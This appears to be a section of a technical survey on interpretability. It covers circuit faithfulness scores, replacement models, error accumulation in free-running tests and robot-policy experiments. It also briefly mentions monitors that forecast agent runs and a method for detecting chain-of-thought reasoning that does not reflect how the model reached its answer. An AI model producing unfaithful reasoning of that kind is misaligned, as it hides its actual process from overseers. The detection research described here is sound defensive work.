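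Forecasts improve when the forecaster has seen how other runs of the same task ended. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained a network that compares a new run with earlier successes and failures on its task. On complete runs, its AUROC was 0.93 to 0.95 for customer-service tasks and 0.78 to 0.87 for medical ones. Partway through a run, the network made a forecast only if its confidence was at least 90%. It made early forecasts for 45% of customer-service runs, and 84% of those forecasts were correct, so it was somewhat overconfident. Its early forecasts on medical tasks were close to chance. On benchmarks missing from its training data, it did no better than an untrained network.

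*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta, 2026) provides the closest counterpart to rerun consistency for tool-using agents. Its monitor used three partial runs to predict how much an agent's full runs would vary, with an average AUROC of 0.81. The monitor measures only stability, and an agent can be consistently wrong.

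## Circuits and replacement models tested on a single token

A trained forecaster can predict a model's answers without showing how the model arrives at them. To find out how, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, build surrogates from the network's own parts. A circuit is a small set of the network's components that still works when the researcher overwrites the rest. A replacement model is the whole network with some parts swapped for more readable ones. Researchers usually test both by how well they predict one token.

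### Keeping a circuit and overwriting the rest

Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, describes the standard test for GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. It has 144 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 12 MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which process each token's position separately. Each component feeds all the later ones, which makes about 32,000 connections. The test has four steps:

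1. Choose a prompt that produces the behaviour. For example, the model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" with "John".
2. Change a name so that the answer changes, run the model on this corrupted prompt, and record the signal on every connection.
3. Run the original prompt again, but overwrite every connection outside the circuit with its recorded signal.
4. Compare the circuit's next-token probabilities at the end of the prompt with those of the full model.

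The faithfulness score is

f = 1 − KL/KL_cut,

where KL is the divergence between the two sets of probabilities and KL_cut is the divergence when the researcher overwrites every connection. This is a skill score with an empty circuit as the baseline. If the divergence is 0.1 nats for the circuit and 2 nats for the empty circuit, f is 0.95. Scores can be very high for small circuits. On prompts such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which the model completes with "he", Khadka found a circuit that scored 0.995 with 390 connections, about 1.2% of the total.

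Many studies use the margin between the right answer and a wrong one instead. If m(C) is the circuit's margin, m(G) the full model's and m(∅) the empty circuit's, the score is

f = (m(C) − m(∅))/(m(G) − m(∅)).

This score exceeds 1 if the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) adds a stricter check, "hard faithfulness", which tests whether the circuit and the model output the same token at the final position. This is the closest of the three measures to one-step fidelity.

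### Swapping in readable parts

The best-known replacement model comes from the AI company Anthropic. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a "cross-layer transcoder". This is a network of up to 10 million units, called features, that learns to reproduce the MLPs' outputs. Only about 88 features are active on a typical token, and many of them correspond to something a person can recognise, such as the word "digital". The output of the MLP in layer ℓ is approximated by

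ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_(k→ℓ) a_k,

where a_k lists how active the features of layer k are, W_(k→ℓ) holds learned weights, and the sum covers layer ℓ and all the layers before it. The attention layers stay as they were.

The largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to leave out trivial ones.

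The match isn't better partly because errors build up from layer to layer. The transcoder learned from the original model's internal states, but in the replacement model each layer receives states that earlier replacements have altered. Its training was therefore a kind of teacher forcing, while predicting even one token is a free run through 17 layers of replaced MLPs. Each layer can add a new error and magnify the earlier ones, as each step can in a weather forecast. For this reason, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction (the error in each layer's output) from replacement (how well the whole altered model matches the original).

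To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a "local replacement model" that gives exactly the original model's output on that prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each reconstructed output and the true one, and add it back as a constant error term. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and the factors that rescale the model's internal states.

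The corrections guarantee the match, so it isn't evidence that the features describe the model correctly. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it further away. They tested how soon the two models diverge by making the same small change inside both. One layer later, the effects were still fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies compounded over later layers. The size of the effects diverged much more than their direction.

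The corrections also prevent the local replacement model from continuing a text by itself, because each new token needs its own error terms and attention pattern, which have to come from running the original model again. The local replacement model can still help explain a token that the original has produced.

### The expected run of matching tokens

The full replacement model, without corrections, could write text. Suppose that it picks the same token as the original with probability a at every step, independently of the other steps, and that both models always choose their top token. The chance of exactly k matches followed by a mismatch is a^k(1 − a). Averaging k over these probabilities gives the expected number of matching tokens before the first mismatch,

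a/(1 − a).

| Agreement per token | Expected matching tokens |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 97.7% | about 42 |
| 98.7% | about 76 |
| 99.7% | about 332 |

The first row is Anthropic's replacement model. The 98.7% comes from *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), which compared a 0.6-billion-parameter model with its replacement on prompts about storing and using memories. The two figures don't show that the newer replacement is better, because Anthropic's test left out the easy tokens. When agreement is this high, small changes in it have a large effect on the expected run. In the rows on either side of 98.7%, one percentage point less agreement cuts the run from 76 tokens to 42, and one point more extends it to 332.

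For Anthropic's model, one token is probably too low an estimate of the expected run. If 60% of tokens in ordinary text were easy and matched 98% of the time, while the rest matched 50% of the time, overall agreement would be 79% and the expected run would be 3.7 tokens. Mismatches may also cluster in certain texts, as errors seemed to in some of the rock-paper-scissors runs. That would lengthen the average run further.

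The replacement model could be less accurate on long texts than on the short test prompts, because each token in a long text draws on many earlier positions whose internal states already contain errors. The prompts also came from existing documents rather than the model's own writing. Even if the replacement model does diverge, the first mismatch may be only a harmless synonym.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

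A faithfulness score measured on one token can be misleading even for that token. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the better of two circuits of the same size gets the higher faithfulness score. One of their tasks, Greater-Than, uses prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the next two digits should give a later year. They took a published circuit of 235 connections and made rival circuits by replacing between one connection and 75% of them.

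Each circuit's faithfulness was scored by its KL divergence from the full model on 100 prompts, and its behaviour by how often it gave a valid year on 100 other prompts. A pair of circuits counted as misranked if the one with the lower divergence gave valid years less often.

The result depended on what replaced the missing signals. With resampling, which uses signals from another prompt, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of pairs, and the circuit it ranked higher gave valid years 1.2 percentage points less often on average. With zeros, it misranked 53.4% of pairs, which is worse than chance, and the average shortfall was 25.5 points.

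The comparison favours resampling, because a circuit can't run unless something replaces the rest of the model, and Geng and colleagues also used resampling to measure behaviour. The 53.4% therefore shows that the two kinds of overwriting disagree, and it is evidence against using zeros only if resampling is the better standard. A published circuit for the task with John and Mary gives some support for resampling, since it gave the full model's answer 99% of the time under that method. But when circuits found by four automatic search methods were compared in pairs, faithfulness under resampling misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the search method.

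This happens partly because the overwritten signals are also inputs to the circuit, so its components no longer work under normal conditions. Geng and colleagues chose 100 persistent cases of misranking and restored some of the original signals, which reversed the misranking in 96. Because they selected these cases, the result doesn't show how often overwriting causes misranking in general.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports an extreme case of the same sensitivity. When the researchers overwrote everything outside their chosen attention heads with averages from ordinary text, the margin of the right answer fell from 1.13 nats to about −0.8, and the behaviour disappeared entirely. When they used averages from closely matched prompts instead, a final set of 189 heads did better than the whole model.

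KL divergence can also misrank circuits because it doesn't measure whether a circuit has the same top token as the model. Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 51% and 49%. A circuit that gives them 49% and 51% has a divergence of only 0.0008 nats but picks the wrong token. A circuit that gives them 90% and 10% has a divergence of 0.49 nats and picks the right one. The second circuit better predicts what the model will write if the model always takes its top token, but the first is almost perfect if the model samples.

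### Other phrasings and unfamiliar inputs

A long run keeps producing new inputs, so it matters whether a circuit found on one set of prompts works on others. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made 32 variants of four simple tasks by changing the sentence structure, the number of items or the subject matter. Using three language models, they searched for a circuit on each variant and tested it on related variants of the same task.

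In only 43 of 136 pairs of circuits did each circuit work on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. In one task, the prompt lists objects in boxes and the model must name the contents of one box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The model seems to use partly different components depending on where the object appears in the list.

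A circuit that works across a whole dataset may combine several mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the box task, and a circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition. When Rai and colleagues searched for a circuit on an equal mixture of the two tasks, they found one that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Someone who saw only the last two scores could easily conclude that the model solves both tasks in the same way.

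Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, had already found a similar problem in simpler methods. They trained small language models to predict the closing brackets in sequences of nested brackets. Then they simplified an attention layer by cutting its internal description of each token from 32 numbers to as few as four. On familiar patterns, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often made a different prediction.

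Another simplification erred in the opposite direction, by outperforming the original model. It made each token attend to only one earlier token, and it matched the original well except on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model slightly more often. This made it a worse predictor of the original, as with the regression that flew the lunar lander better than its agent did.

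Friedman and colleagues also trained models to complete Java code one character at a time. The simplified versions were again less faithful on unfamiliar languages, such as PHP and Go. Faithfulness tended to drop more on predictions that depend on one precise fact, such as which bracket is still open, than on those with many local clues. If the same is true of agents, their simplified models may fail first on the steps that require the most exact reasoning.

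### Tests that go beyond one token

Some researchers score only the first token even when the answer is longer, sometimes for good reason. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), a box may contain several objects, and the model can correctly list them in any order. The researchers therefore checked whether the right objects were among the most likely first tokens, so that a circuit didn't lose points for changing the order.

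*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) identified circuits using tests on the first token of an answer, such as the "2" in "2 * 5", then scored them on complete answers, which were still only a few tokens long. The results were broadly similar on two spelling tasks, but most circuits from language tasks became less faithful on a task that required extracting part of a calculation.

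No published test appears to have let a circuit or an interpretable replacement model write a long text by itself and compared the result with the original model's. The closest work on language models is *Looped Latent Attention* (2026), which compressed the information that a model stores about earlier tokens. This saves memory but doesn't make the model easier to understand. On text written by the original model, the compressed version's next-token probabilities were close to the original's. But when it solved maths problems by itself, its accuracy fell much faster with length than the original's, and some of its longest solutions never ended. Training it on its own text, the same remedy as in DAgger, fixed most of the problem.

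Image generators provide a short free run, because each step starts from the result of the previous one. FLUX.1[schnell] turns noise into a picture in four steps. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 of the model's MLPs with transcoders, without error terms, and generated images for 512 prompts. In the examples shown, the layout, objects and style stayed the same, while textures, small objects and sharp edges changed. This is encouraging, but errors have little time to grow in four steps.

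In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested simulated robots over whole runs. They studied two networks, OpenVLA and π0.5, that turn camera images and written instructions into robot arm movements. At every step of a run, they replaced one layer's internal state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, which describes the state using about 64 active features. They measured how much of the state's variance the reconstruction explained and how often the robot completed its task.

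| Network and layer | Variance explained | Success, original | Success, rebuilt state |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 image and language part, layer 11 | 96.3% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| π0.5 movement part, layer 17 | 95.9% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

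At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the rebuilt state explained 99.9% of the variance, yet the robot never completed a task. In π0.5, the rebuilt states in the table explained less of the variance, but the success rate didn't drop. It also stayed above 95% at the six other layers tested.

Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the networks choose movements. OpenVLA writes each movement as seven tokens, each with 256 possible values, so a small error can switch a token to another value. Even if each token were right 99% of the time, the whole movement would be right only 93% of the time. Failed runs typically ended in a stall. Once the network commands almost no movement, the camera image stays the same, so the network gets no new information that could change its command. In terms of copies A and B, the chance of recovery is close to zero. Errors at layer 31 can grow the least because it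 is nearest the output. By contrast, π0.5 produces continuous movements, which a small error changes only slightly.

This explanation is plausible, but a rebuilt state can explain a high share of the variance and still produce the wrong movement. Suppose 1,000 units of variance in the internal state have no effect on the movement and one unit determines it. A rebuilt state could lose that one unit and still explain 99.9% of the variance. The robot would then fail because each movement was wrong from the start, not because errors had accumulated. Comparing the movements chosen from rebuilt and original states on the same recorded images would help distinguish these explanations, but Jin and colleagues report only success rates for this test.

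Success rates also measure only the outcome, not the path. In another test, Jin and colleagues switched off single features and compared the path of the robot's hand with its path in an unaltered run. Even when both runs succeeded, switching off features linked to key moments of the task shifted the path by an average of 4.5 cm.

### What a circuit is meant to explain

Researchers who study circuits can reply that they were trying to explain a mechanism, not predict an agent's run. Ameisen and colleagues use their method to explain why a model chose one token on one prompt, and they call the explanation only "locally valid". They treat it as a hypothesis to test in the original model, so the replacement model doesn't have to be accurate about anything else.

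Researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model's features suggested that one group of components works out the last digit while another estimates the size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, but the same reasoning would predict 92, so the account isn't complete. The experiment still supports the idea of two separate groups, and it didn't require a long rollout.

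This is a good defence of circuits as explanations of single tokens, but some researchers want more. Friedman and colleagues hope that understanding a model will help predict what it does in unfamiliar situations, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* takes the view that a replacement model should be able to explain behaviour by itself. A free-running test is relevant to both aims.

Local explanations could still help explain a long run if a few tokens largely decide its outcome, as in the resampling experiments. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) trace only selected tokens, because tracing every token of a long chain of reasoning would take too much computation. In each sentence, they look for tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different choice would have changed what followed.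 They then trace the computation around those tokens to detect written reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. The model itself writes all the text, so the method doesn't test whether a circuit could predict the next sentence.
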